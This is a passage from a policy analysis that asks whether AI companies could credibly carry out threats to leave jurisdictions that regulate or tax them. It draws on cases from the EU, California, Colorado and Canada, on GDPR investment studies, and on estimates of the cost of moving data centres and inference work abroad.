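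In Wossnig's analysis, a 10% levy on the value of AI recognised in the country raises about 3.7% of output. It raises the same amount when AI servers move abroad and the share located at home falls from 100% to 20%. A 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves the country raises about 3.9% of output, also regardless of where the servers are.

The levy falls on value recognised in the country, so the location of the servers cannot affect it, and Wossnig acknowledges that the result follows from this definition. The simulation shows that a company cannot escape such a tax by moving its hardware, and that a government worried about relocation can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to tax. It isn't evidence of how companies behave, because the definition determines the result.

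The company can also respond by offering less AI, as it does in another version of the simulation when the tax reduces its income. Output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, and the levy raises 5% to 25% less than it would if the company did not react. Tax revenue still rises with the rate up to 40%, the highest rate Wossnig tried. Wossnig caps the damage in each period, so raising the tax could lower revenue outside the range of the simulation. A government considering such a levy should worry more about a worse service than about the company moving its computing elsewhere.

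In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen discuss taxes on data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond to such taxes by computing elsewhere, though this warning is weaker if other governments adopt similar taxes. They think taxes on consumption are harder to escape, as does Wossnig.

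But a tax on sales cannot always replace a tax on servers. Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on customers' use of AI does not cover the computing used to train a model before it goes on sale. It also does little for people whose electricity bills have risen because of a nearby data centre if most of the centre's customers live elsewhere. A state that taxes data centres for this reason may lose some of them, but it is also spared the strain they would put on its grid, so it should have less reason to give in to a threat to build elsewhere.

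The AI companies' home government is in a weaker position than Wossnig's Britain if it taxes them for being based there. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal charge on American AI providers for each token, the small chunk of text that models read and write. Critics replied that this would make foreign models more attractive, and Wossnig agrees that the objection holds for a tax on providers in their home country. By the same logic, the objection would be much weaker if Washington taxed AI used in the United States, whoever supplied it.

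The table shows which rules a company could escape by relocating and which by withdrawing from the market.

| What brings a company under the rule | Example | Would relocation escape it? | Would market withdrawal escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the place | Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use | Yes, if the servers move | No |
| Being based in the place | A US tax on American AI providers | Yes, if the company's legal home moves | No |
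| Doing business in the place | SB 1047, as its sponsor read it | No | Yes |
| Revenue from customers in the place | Wossnig's levy on AI | No | Yes |
| Offering one product in the place | Canada's law on news links | No | Yes, by dropping that product |

### OpenAI and the EU

In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. The draft then would have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, with extra obligations before they could go on sale, and required companies to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. According to TNW's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023), Altman reversed himself a day later and wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

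OpenAI developed its models in the United States, so it could only withdraw and give up one of the world's largest markets. Altman's statement also may not have been a threat. He spoke of technical limits to what was possible, and a company that says it will leave because it cannot comply with a law is making a prediction rather than a threat.

OpenAI stayed, but the EU changed the rule it had objected to. The final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as high-risk by default and set separate duties for their providers. It is hard to say how much Altman's remark contributed to the change. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to sell in the EU under the law as passed, but not whether it would have accepted the draft.

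TNW listed other threats to withdraw, by Google in Australia, WhatsApp in the UK, Meta in Europe and Microsoft in some American states, and noted that none had come true. The list omitted Facebook's threat to block news in Australia, which the company carried out for about a week in February 2021, until the government agreed to amend a law that would have made it pay publishers.

Companies that stay in the EU hold back individual products. The blog TechTrenches reports that Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features there, Meta withheld versions of its Llama model that handle images, and Google delayed its Gemini model. It also reports that none of the large companies fined under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left the European market. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the largest under that law, was less than three days of its 2025 revenue. A regulator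 should expect many more partial withdrawals than complete ones, since a company that drops one feature keeps the rest of its sales.

### California

Opponents of SB 1047 made different claims. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) predicted that compliance costs would push small teams to other states or countries, and added that even slight migration could hurt California's budget. Google called California potentially one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation. More than 130 founders joined Y Combinator in a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In these statements, neither Google nor Meta promised to leave. The venture capitalists were worried about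 start-ups, most of which could not have afforded to train a model that the bill covered.

The veto meant that nobody found out what the companies would have done. A year later, on 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of it took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

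There is no sign of an exodus in the months that followed. When he signed the bill, the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. In February 2026, Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *AI and California's Future* (2026) counted 33 of the top 50 privately held AI companies there and reported that Bay Area AI companies had raised $122 billion in 2025, more than three quarters of all American investment in AI. The two counts may use different lists, so the increase of one is not evidence of growth. They also come from a governor proud of the industry and a business group that represents it, though the group had good reason to report any departures it found.

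SB 53 is still a weak test of the claims about SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower and very light-touch, so C, the cost of staying, was small. A company that would have left over SB 1047 might stay under SB 53. Moving to some other states also avoids fewer rules than it used to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to similar measures in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, though a company could still choose Texas or Florida.

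The business group was worried about diversion. California accounted for 43% of American tech layoffs in 2025, about 73,500 jobs, while Texas led the states in tech job growth in 2024. These figures cover the whole technology sector, and California's losses began in mid-2022, more than three years before SB 53. The losses may reflect high costs or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the figures provide little evidence about the effect of AI rules.

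The California Chamber of Commerce has warned that strict rules keeping minors off chatbots could "easily push the AI industry out of California", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026). Such rules protect children in California, so a company that moved to Nevada would still have to follow them for its Californian users. Catherine Bracy, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the threat of departure the industry's "ace up their sleeves". The threat works on politicians partly because the state receives an estimated $10 billion in income tax withheld by technology companies, an amount that AI has increased.

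Some technology companies, including Oracle, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla, have moved their headquarters out of California, so threats to leave aren't absurd. But a company can move its headquarters without moving its work. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, then opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023.

OpenAI's talk of leaving over its restructuring involved much more money than any safety rule. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that about $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring. A company facing a loss of that size could afford an expensive move. But moving its headquarters to another state would not by itself have ended the California Attorney General's authority, because he supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.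 OpenAI's promise to stay is subject to its boards' duties under Delaware law, so the agreement would allow the directors to move the company if they concluded that those duties required it.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by computer systems in important decisions such as hiring or healthcare. It applies to companies that do business in the state. More than 300 business leaders have argued that the state's regulations, including this law, are pushing companies out, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

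The best-documented departure is Palantir's. The data analysis company moved its headquarters from California to Denver in 2020 and then to Miami in early 2026. Palantir had named Colorado's AI law in its securities filings as a possible burden on its business, but moving would have done little to relieve that burden, because the law would still apply to the company if it did business in Colorado. Palantir has moved its headquarters twice in six years, so it probably finds such moves cheap, and it may have had several reasons for this one.

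A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies whose jobs Colorado had lost since 2019. The count combines companies that left with companies that considered Colorado and chose another state. It also starts five years before the AI law and leaves out companies that moved in. Governor Jared Polis said far more companies were moving in than leaving.

Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, complained about regulatory delays to its projects. He said "We might leave" and named Texas and North Carolina as states that would welcome the company. Brianna Titone, one of the AI law's sponsors, called such warnings a scare tactic.

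Colorado's lawmakers began to give way in the spring of 2026, when they introduced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one, delay it and let companies correct violations before facing penalties. The threats to leave may have helped, but Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had also sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department had joined the case.

### Canada

Meta followed through on its threat to stop carrying news in Canada over the Online News Act. The Act, passed in June 2023, makes the largest online platforms pay news publishers when news appears on their services. From August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

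The test explains why this threat was credible. The law applied only to platforms that made news available, so Meta escaped the entire cost by dropping news. It gave up very little, because it kept its Canadian users and advertisers, and news links made up, by its own account, less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

Google faced the same law and also threatened to remove news links. It kept them after agreeing in November 2023 to pay publishers C$100 million a year. Both companies could have escaped the law by removing news, but doing so would have hurt Google more, because a search engine is noticeably worse without news, and this gave Google more reason to bargain.

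Meta's block is therefore poor evidence that an AI company would leave a country, but much better evidence that it would withhold a feature. An AI company could similarly refuse to release an image generator or a new model where a particular rule applied to that product. Such a threat is most believable when the product is a small part of the company's sales and the rule covers nothing else it sells.

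### What people say and what they do

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Munich organisation appliedAI, working with AI industry associations, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. About 16% were considering either giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. That figure combines two very different plans. The associations' members also had an interest in lighter rules, and founders could say they were considering a move without committing to one.

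The start-ups may also have misjudged the law. According to TechTrenches, a third of them expected their systems to count as high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. If the Commission was right, many start-ups were reacting to costs they would never have to pay, but if the start-ups were right, the Commission had underestimated how much the law would cost.

Threats to close workplaces during American union drives provide a much larger sample. For *Raw Power* (2000), Bronfenbrenner surveyed the lead union organisers in 407 elections held in 1998 and 1999. In 51% of them, the employer had threatened to close all or part of the workplace if the union won. Unions won 38% of the elections with such threats and 51% of those without. Her later study, *No Holds Barred* (2009), found threats in 57% of elections.

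Employers rarely followed through, at least at first. Only ten of the 407 had closed all or part of the workplace when Bronfenbrenner wrote, five after the union had won and five after it had lost. Unions won about 44% of the elections, so the closure rate was 2.8% after a union victory and 2.2% after a defeat. She cautioned that it might be too soon to tell, because in her earlier sample, from 1993 to 1995, 15% of workplaces had closed within three years.

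Data in her full report, *Uneasy Terrain*, suggest that most threats were empty, but that employers who made them were more likely to shut something down. Among employers in its sample of first-contract negotiations, 12% had shut all or part of their facilities after the election, and 67% of those shutdowns followed a threat. Bronfenbrenner's win rates imply that employers had made threats in about 44% of the elections that unions won. If the same was true of this sample, roughly 18% of employers who made threats shut something down, compared with 7% of those who did not.

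The union figures also show that employers in a mobile industry can benefit from that mobility without threatening to move. In industries that could easily move, such as manufacturing, unions won 37% of elections when the employer made no threat and 32% when it did. In less mobile industries, they won 58% without a threat and 46% with one. Bronfenbrenner concludes that workers in mobile industries already knew their jobs could leave. The effect of the threats is harder to isolate, because employers who made them were also more likely to use other tactics, such as firing union activists.

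A state government, unlike most groups of workers, can study the company's finances and hire experts before it decides.

### Investment after the GDPR

Studies of investment record where people put their money, so they don't rely on threats. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It compares industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that do not, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law. This reduces the risk of mistaking a general slump in Europe, or a worldwide change in data businesses, for an effect of the law.

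Financing rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the comparison groups. An earlier version of the study, with a simpler design, similarly found that European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals and the amount invested by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year, according to NBER's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). The summary puts EU venture investment at about 0.2% of GDP, so the loss was probably around 5% of that investment. Two of the earlier version's researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy research group.

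American investors diverted some of their new investment away from Europe, while investment by Europeans showed no statistically significant decline. The studies count deals, so they cannot show whether any companies left, but the large American platforms stayed.

The result may seem odd, because the GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world if they offer services to people in the EU, so moving does little to escape it. A likely explanation is that a start-up in Berlin needs European customers from its first day, whereas a start-up in Austin can grow for years on American customers and deal with the GDPR later. The avoidable share can therefore be close to zero for Google and fairly high for an investor choosing between two young companies. A government that finds its largest companies cannot escape a rule should still check whether new ones will start elsewhere.

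*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier study of the same law, found much smaller effects between its adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. Investors seem to have reacted when the law began to cost money. If AI companies behave similarly, a lack of movement in the first few months after a bill passes is weak evidence that they will stay. But American investors' retreat from European deals also eased over time, so a fall in the first year can overstate the lasting damage.

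These findings contradict the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets, at least for American venture capital after the GDPR. They are easier to reconcile with the article's other evidence, such as a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. A loss of about 5% of venture investment is also fairly small for the economy as a whole, though not for the start-ups that did not get funding.

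Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved to the United States, according to the blog TechTrenches. The blog attributes this partly to regulation, but also to Europe's many languages, cautious investors and limited capital. A move can also be mostly a change in where the company is registered. Lovable, a fast-growing AI company, is registered in Delaware, but a Swedish team builds its product.

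### The threats that worked

These cases are weak evidence that companies almost never carry out threats to leave. They are a biased sample, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that persuades the government.

Suppose companies make 100 threats to relocate and would carry out 40 of them if governments stood firm. Governments can partly tell which threats are real, so they give way to 30 of the 40 real threats and 20 of the 60 bluffs. They stand firm against the other 50, of which 10 are real. Someone counting departures in those 50 cases would conclude that companies carry out 20% of their threats, half the true share. This underestimate grows as governments get better at recognising real threats.

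Bronfenbrenner's data have the same gap, because they leave out union drives that collapsed before a vote, including those in which the employer's threats frightened workers into giving up. SB 1047 can't show whether companies would have left, because it was vetoed before any of them had to choose. In the EU and Colorado, lawmakers softened or began to rewrite their rules, so companies that stayed may have done so under terms they had helped to change.

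Other gaps make threats look more serious than they are. Newspapers cover companies that leave but not those that quietly comply, so a list drawn from news reports will overrepresent departures. Companies can also move for unrelated reasons and blame a rule that lawmakers are already debating, as Palantir may have done.

These problems affect the GDPR studies much less. The EU brought the law into force despite the objections, and the researchers counted deals across whole industries, whether or not anyone had threatened to leave.

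## Estimate the cost of moving compute

The investors in the GDPR studies could redirect their money within months. Compute is harder to redirect, and how much harder depends on how a company moves it. The company could unplug its chips and ship them abroad. It could leave them running and build its next data centre in another country, which is diversion. Or it could rent machines abroad and send its work to them over the internet. Shipping the chips from one large site could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in lost revenue, whereas some work on rented machines can move to another country at almost no cost.

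### Where the compute is and who owns it

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance and China had 15%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.) Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates measure different things, so the slightly lower US share in the second does not show that compute is leaving the country.

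Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the best-known AI developers own very little. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a specialist in renting out AI chips), and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. For OpenAI or Anthropic, moving compute would mean moving rental contracts, while Google and Meta would have to leave buildings behind.

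Whether an AI company rents its data centres affects what its home government would lose if it left. If OpenAI left the United States, the data centres it rents would still be there, and their owners might quickly find another tenant. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, to its rival Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

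The size of the largest developers also limits where they can go. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, puts the EU's share at less than 5% (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). OpenAI could not have moved all its work to the EU even if it had rented every AI chip there.

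### Shipping chips that are already running

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, so most of the investment could in principle be moved. The cost of moving it is mainly the revenue lost while the chips are out of service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it is new and fully running. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months from delivery to start earning money, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

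If dismantling, shipping and reinstalling the chips takes three months in total, the company loses nearly $600 million in revenue. It saves little except electricity, which costs less than 5% of revenue in the Carnegie model. In the same model, opening a new site three months late costs $178 million. Opening late costs less because the company can also buy its chips later, so they don't lose value during the delay as chips in transit do.

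The chips also need a site with power. If the company has none ready abroad, it will have to wait about two years for one even in the fastest countries, and the model assumes that operators replace their chips every four years. A sensible company would therefore keep its chips running at home until the new site had power. By then they would be worth much less, so it would usually do better to sell them or leave them in place and buy new chips for the new site. Shipping the old chips makes sense mainly for a company that expects its home government to seize them or shut them down.

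A company whose compute is growing quickly can move most of it abroad without shipping existing hardware, by putting new capacity there. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a company growing at that rate put all its new capacity abroad, 75% of its compute would be there a year after the first foreign sites opened, and 94% after two years. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep growing this fast once they use most of the world's supply, so the shift might take longer.

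### What a new data centre is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre and worked out what it would be worth in each of ten countries. A site of this size is large, but it has only about a tenth of the capacity of the biggest one running in March 2026. Its life-cycle value is

V = Σ (Rₜ − Kₜ − Oₜ − Tₜ)/1.06ᵗ + 8E/1.06ᴺ.

In year t, R is revenue, K is spending on chips and buildings, O is running costs and T is tax. The model assumes that the operator can at first rent out each chip for $10 an hour, that this price falls as better chips appear, and that customers use the chips 70% of the time. The formula divides by 1.06 for every year of waiting because large technology companies pay roughly 6% a year, after inflation, for capital. The last term estimates the site's remaining value in year N, after twelve years of operation, as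 eight times E, the average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

For a site in the United States, V comes to about $10 billion.

If a project starts a year late, every cost and every payment arrives a year later, so V is divided by 1.06 and falls by 5.7%, or about $570 million. The full model gives a loss of about $550 million. Discounting therefore explains nearly all of the loss, and the estimate excludes whatever an AI developer might lose to rivals during that year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the loss to rivals could be large, since a developer with more compute can build better models and win more customers. For a company in a close race, $550 million is probably an underestimate.

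Time to power, which the paper measures from project approval to the first running chips, varies widely between countries. It is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average for an operator that waits for a grid connection and one that runs on its own gas turbines until the connection arrives. In the United States, these approaches take 30 and 18 months respectively.

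These are judgements based on a limited number of projects, some of them unfinished. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and less in the others. The UAE's figure is based largely on Stargate UAE, a very large site planned for OpenAI. Epoch AI did not expect its first phase to be complete until about January 2028. The American figure applies to places that welcome data centres, such as Texas, and would be too low for California.

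### Delay, electricity and tax breaks

The table shows what several changes would cost the American site. The last column converts each loss into months of delay, at $543 million a year. This simple scaling does not come from the paper.

| Change | Value lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | $543 million | 12 months |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million | 10 months |
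| State tax breaks end | $338 million | 7 months |
| A 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million | 4 months |
| The immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million | 1 month |

(The model counts time in whole years, which makes short delays look slightly too expensive. This is why it puts a three-month delay at $178 million, more than a quarter of the cost of a full year.)

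Comparing costs with delays helps in judging threats to leave a single state. If a state ended its tax breaks, a company would have a reason to build elsewhere only if the other state could connect the site no more than about seven months later than the first. A tax that raised the price of electricity by 10% would cost the site about $44 million, roughly as much as a one-month delay. Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use would have to be high to outweigh even a modest advantage in speed.

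Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than anything else a government can influence. Their figures support this for changes within the United States but explain differences between countries less convincingly. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American, according to the paper. Tripling the American site's electricity price would cost it about $880 million, if the loss grows in proportion, while the UK's ten extra months of delay would cost about $450 million. On this rough scaling, which is not the paper's, expensive electricity would harm a British site more than delay would. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to shelve its UK data centre, which it made partly because of energy costs.

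### A rule that costs $300 million

Suppose an American rule would cost each new 100-megawatt site $300 million over its life, and a company threatens to build its next site in Germany or the UAE instead. Assume for now that by building there it would escape the whole cost, receive no subsidy and face no penalty. By the earlier test, the threat is credible if M, the value the company gives up by building abroad, is less than $300 million.

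Germany ranks last of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, below where the UAE would rank in a prolonged war. In that scenario the UAE is 7.8% behind the United States, so a German site must be worth at least $780 million less than an American one. A threat to move compute from the United States to Germany is therefore not credible. As a rough check, a German site would take 18 months longer to open, and the paper estimates that an 18-month delay to an American site would cost $877 million.

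If there were no war in the region, a site in the UAE would be worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, so M would be about −$350 million. The threat to move would be credible, but mostly not because of the rule, since the company would do better in the UAE even without it. If the government dropped the rule to keep the site, it would probably lose the site anyway.

The American and Israeli war with Iran changes this. In the paper's short-war scenario, construction takes six months longer, the costs of everything except computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States, which makes M about $170 million. The threat is still credible, but without the rule the company would now build at home. In the prolonged-war scenario, the delay is a year, those costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1%. M rises to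 about $780 million, and the company stays.

| Next site | Value compared with the United States | M | Gain from building there | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, no war | 3.5% higher | −$350 million | $650 million | Yes, with or without the rule |
| UAE, short war | 1.7% lower | $170 million | $130 million | Yes, because of the rule |
| UAE, prolonged war | 7.8% lower | $780 million | −$480 million | No |
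| Germany | More than 7.8% lower | Over $780 million | Below −$480 million | No |

The percentages come from the paper, while the dollar figures apply them to its round value of $10 billion.

The short-war result is the least robust because it requires the company to avoid at least 57% of the rule's cost by moving, and under many AI rules it could not. A rule about how a developer tests its models usually applies to the developer wherever its chips are. Such rules also tend to cost the company a fixed amount, however many data centres it has. A $300 million cost to a company building a gigawatt of new capacity would be only $30 million per 100 megawatts, too little to justify moving even in the short-war scenario. The $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is about four hours' revenue for one 100-megawatt site.

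### How far to trust the example

The Carnegie model assumes that a site can charge the same prices anywhere, but the paper also finds that 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%. At that rate, a location that let the owner charge just 1% more would be worth an extra $170 million, enough to cancel the UAE's disadvantage in a short war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Google and Amazon charge for an older type of chip and found that prices in most of the countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. Differences of this size could reorder the ranking, so the example is a better guide to how expensive a rule must be to matter than to which country a company would choose.

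Most new compute went to the United States before the war, even though the ranking places the UAE ahead for that period. This is partly because the UAE's advantage applies to a limited number of sites. All the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, so they could not take in much of the American industry. American rules on exporting chips may also have slowed construction there, and investors may have worried about security before the fighting started.

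In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began, five times the rate in the paper's prolonged-war scenario. However, insurance prices may fall quickly once a war ends, and an owner may not insure the whole site.

### Rules that cause delay

A rule that delays construction can make these threats credible much more easily than a safety rule can. If every American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the Carnegie model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A threat to build in Canada would then be credible even if delay were the rule's only effect.

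American states began imposing such delays in the summer of 2026. According to The New Republic, New York suspended new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for a year, and on 3 August Texas announced a moratorium until its energy regulators had audited the industry. Texas's decision matters more for the Carnegie model, which was published two months earlier and used Texas as its example of a favourable place to build. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* reported that there were more than 500 moratoriums across the country by late November. Most were presumably local, and a company can often avoid a local ban by building in the next county.

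The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a state's rules. If one state imposed the $300 million rule on data centres, a company could escape it by building in another state, where national law would be the same and the delay would often be small. It would prefer to stay only if building elsewhere took roughly seven months longer or more. A threat to build the next data centre in another state is therefore among the most credible a company can make, but it does not imply that the company's researchers would move too.

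In the model, a company choosing a site purely on cost would already be building outside Germany and the UK. Those that still build there must have another reason worth hundreds of millions of dollars per site, such as customers who want their data kept in the country. A new rule would drive away only those that already had little advantage in staying. A government with few data centres may lose little if companies carry out a threat to build elsewhere, and may gain much more from faster grid connections.

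### Renting machines abroad

A company that rents machines abroad avoids the two-year wait if someone else has already built what it needs. Supply is tight, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. Large customers tend to get discounts for signing multi-year contracts, so a developer that moved before its contract ended might have to pay for machines in two countries, though the shortage would make it easier to find someone to take over the old contract.

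*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) has the best available analysis of how much work could move. It simulates inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, in ten regions with different electricity prices and carbon emissions, including Virginia, Frankfurt, Dubai and São Paulo. Each hour, the simulation sends every type of request to a region that has spare capacity and can answer within the time allowed. The network delays and data charges come from Microsoft's cloud service, but Luo and Yang assumed the mix of work and the capacity of each region.

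They then compare how much work, measured by the energy it uses, runs outside its home region.

| Case | Work moved | Electricity cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Send work wherever electricity is cheapest | 50.8% | 10.7% |
| Count charges for sending data between regions | 43.6% | 10.2% |
| Also count the loss of stored conversations and partial results | 37.8% | 9.9% |
| Assume all these obstacles are larger | 28.9% | 7.8% |

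Luo and Yang call these scenario outputs, not forecasts. The policy in the first case considers only the price of electricity, while the policy in the others also weighs carbon emissions and delay. Some of the drop from 50.8% to 43.6% therefore comes from the change in policy rather than the data charges. The fall from 43.6% to 28.9% better isolates the effect of the obstacles.

Even the largest of these savings is small. Electricity costs American AI data centres less than 10% of their revenue, so saving a tenth of the bill would be worth less than 1% of revenue. A company would have a stronger reason to move work than any electricity saving in the simulation if running its models elsewhere let it avoid a rule that cost it 2% of its revenue. Luo and Yang do not model such a rule. They also leave out laws that require data to stay in a country, which would reduce the share of work that could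 move.

Where the work goes matters as much as how much of it moves. The largest flow in the simulation, 5.9% of all work, runs from Virginia to Oregon, and the next largest runs from Oregon to Virginia. Work that moves between these states could escape a state tax on computing but would remain under federal law. The largest flow out of the United States, from Virginia to São Paulo, carries only 2% of the work. If the simulation is even roughly right, states have much more reason than the federal government to worry about losing rented work.

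### Training and serving users

The averages combine very different kinds of work. In Luo and Yang's simulation, 98.6% of interactive work, such as live chat and coding assistants, stays in its home region because it needs an answer within 100 to 300 milliseconds. Ordinary question answering can take up to a second and a half, and 77.7% of it stays. Batch work, such as summarising a large archive overnight, can wait for hours, and 79.1% of it goes to regions chosen mainly for their energy.

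The delay limit for interactive work may be too strict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say network delays are not a significant factor in most uses of AI today, though they expect delays to matter more for uses such as robots and live translation. Someone who waits ten seconds for a chatbot to finish an answer is unlikely to notice another fifth of a second. More everyday work could probably move than the simulation suggests, at least for now.

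Training a model involves no users, so like batch work it can be done far from them, but finding a site is harder. A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips working together, and only a handful of countries have sites big enough. A company can divide a million customer requests among small data centres in ten countries, but for its largest training runs it may have only one or two foreign sites to choose from, or none. Training abroad is therefore cheap only if a suitable site already exists. Otherwise the company has to build one, with the costs in the Carnegie model.

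As with Google's book scanning, moving training abroad helps a company avoid only rules that apply to the training itself. Companies often place the servers that handle users' requests near their customers because the customers' governments require it, and they would do this even if their home government had no AI rules. A new foreign data centre that serves local users is therefore poor evidence that its owner is trying to escape regulation.

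### Evidence of building abroad

American companies are planning more data centres abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion programme in Malaysia the day after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which many candidates had campaigned against data centres. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it is looking around the world for sites to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports both, along with a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. Google also plans data centres in Finland, and Meta and Anthropic plan them in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

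It is hard to say how much of this is a response to American rules. A $15 billion programme takes a long time to plan, so the election result cannot have caused the Malaysian one, though Alphabet may have expected the opposition. The people Sunnucks interviewed expected a gradual spread. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise thought that developers would try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before going abroad, and that training was more likely to leave than services for American users. Arnold Platz called it "diversification, not an exodus", but he is not a neutral observer, since he runs an AI recycling company based in Hungary and recommended the country as a destination.

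President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (The Vanguard USA, *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*, 2026). He also threatened a "tremendous tax" on those that did. Neither measure was in force when he spoke, but the threat raises p, the chance of a penalty, for any company choosing a foreign site now.

Latin America has a slightly longer record. The New Republic argues in an opinion article that the industry may be tempted to move there. It lists an $850 million Google data centre in Uruguay, announced in 2024, and a $4.8 billion campus in Mexico by the American company CloudHQ. Installed capacity in Mexico rose by 142% between 2024 and 2026, mostly in the central state of Querétaro. The article calls this a partial escape from the anger in the United States and says it is unrealistic to expect all American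 data centres to follow.

Even "partial escape" may be too strong. Both projects came before New York and Texas imposed their moratoriums. *Many Latin Americans Living Near Data Centers Don't Feel Welcome* (Medina Uribe, Skoknic and colleagues, 2025) reports that Querétaro already had 14 data centres in September 2025. The region also has plenty of customers of its own, and none of these figures separates the data centres that serve them from those that replace an American site. The two projects together cost less than 1% of the roughly $670 billion that the largest American technology companies planned to spend on compute in 2026, although the projects' cost will be spread over several years.

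Companies that go to Latin America to avoid local opposition may face it there too. By 2025, drought had led the authorities to ration water in Colón, one of the two municipalities that together have most of Querétaro's data centres, and some households had running water only one day in three. Medina Uribe and colleagues found that many residents did not yet know that data centres were competing for the water.

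## Estimate how many staff would move

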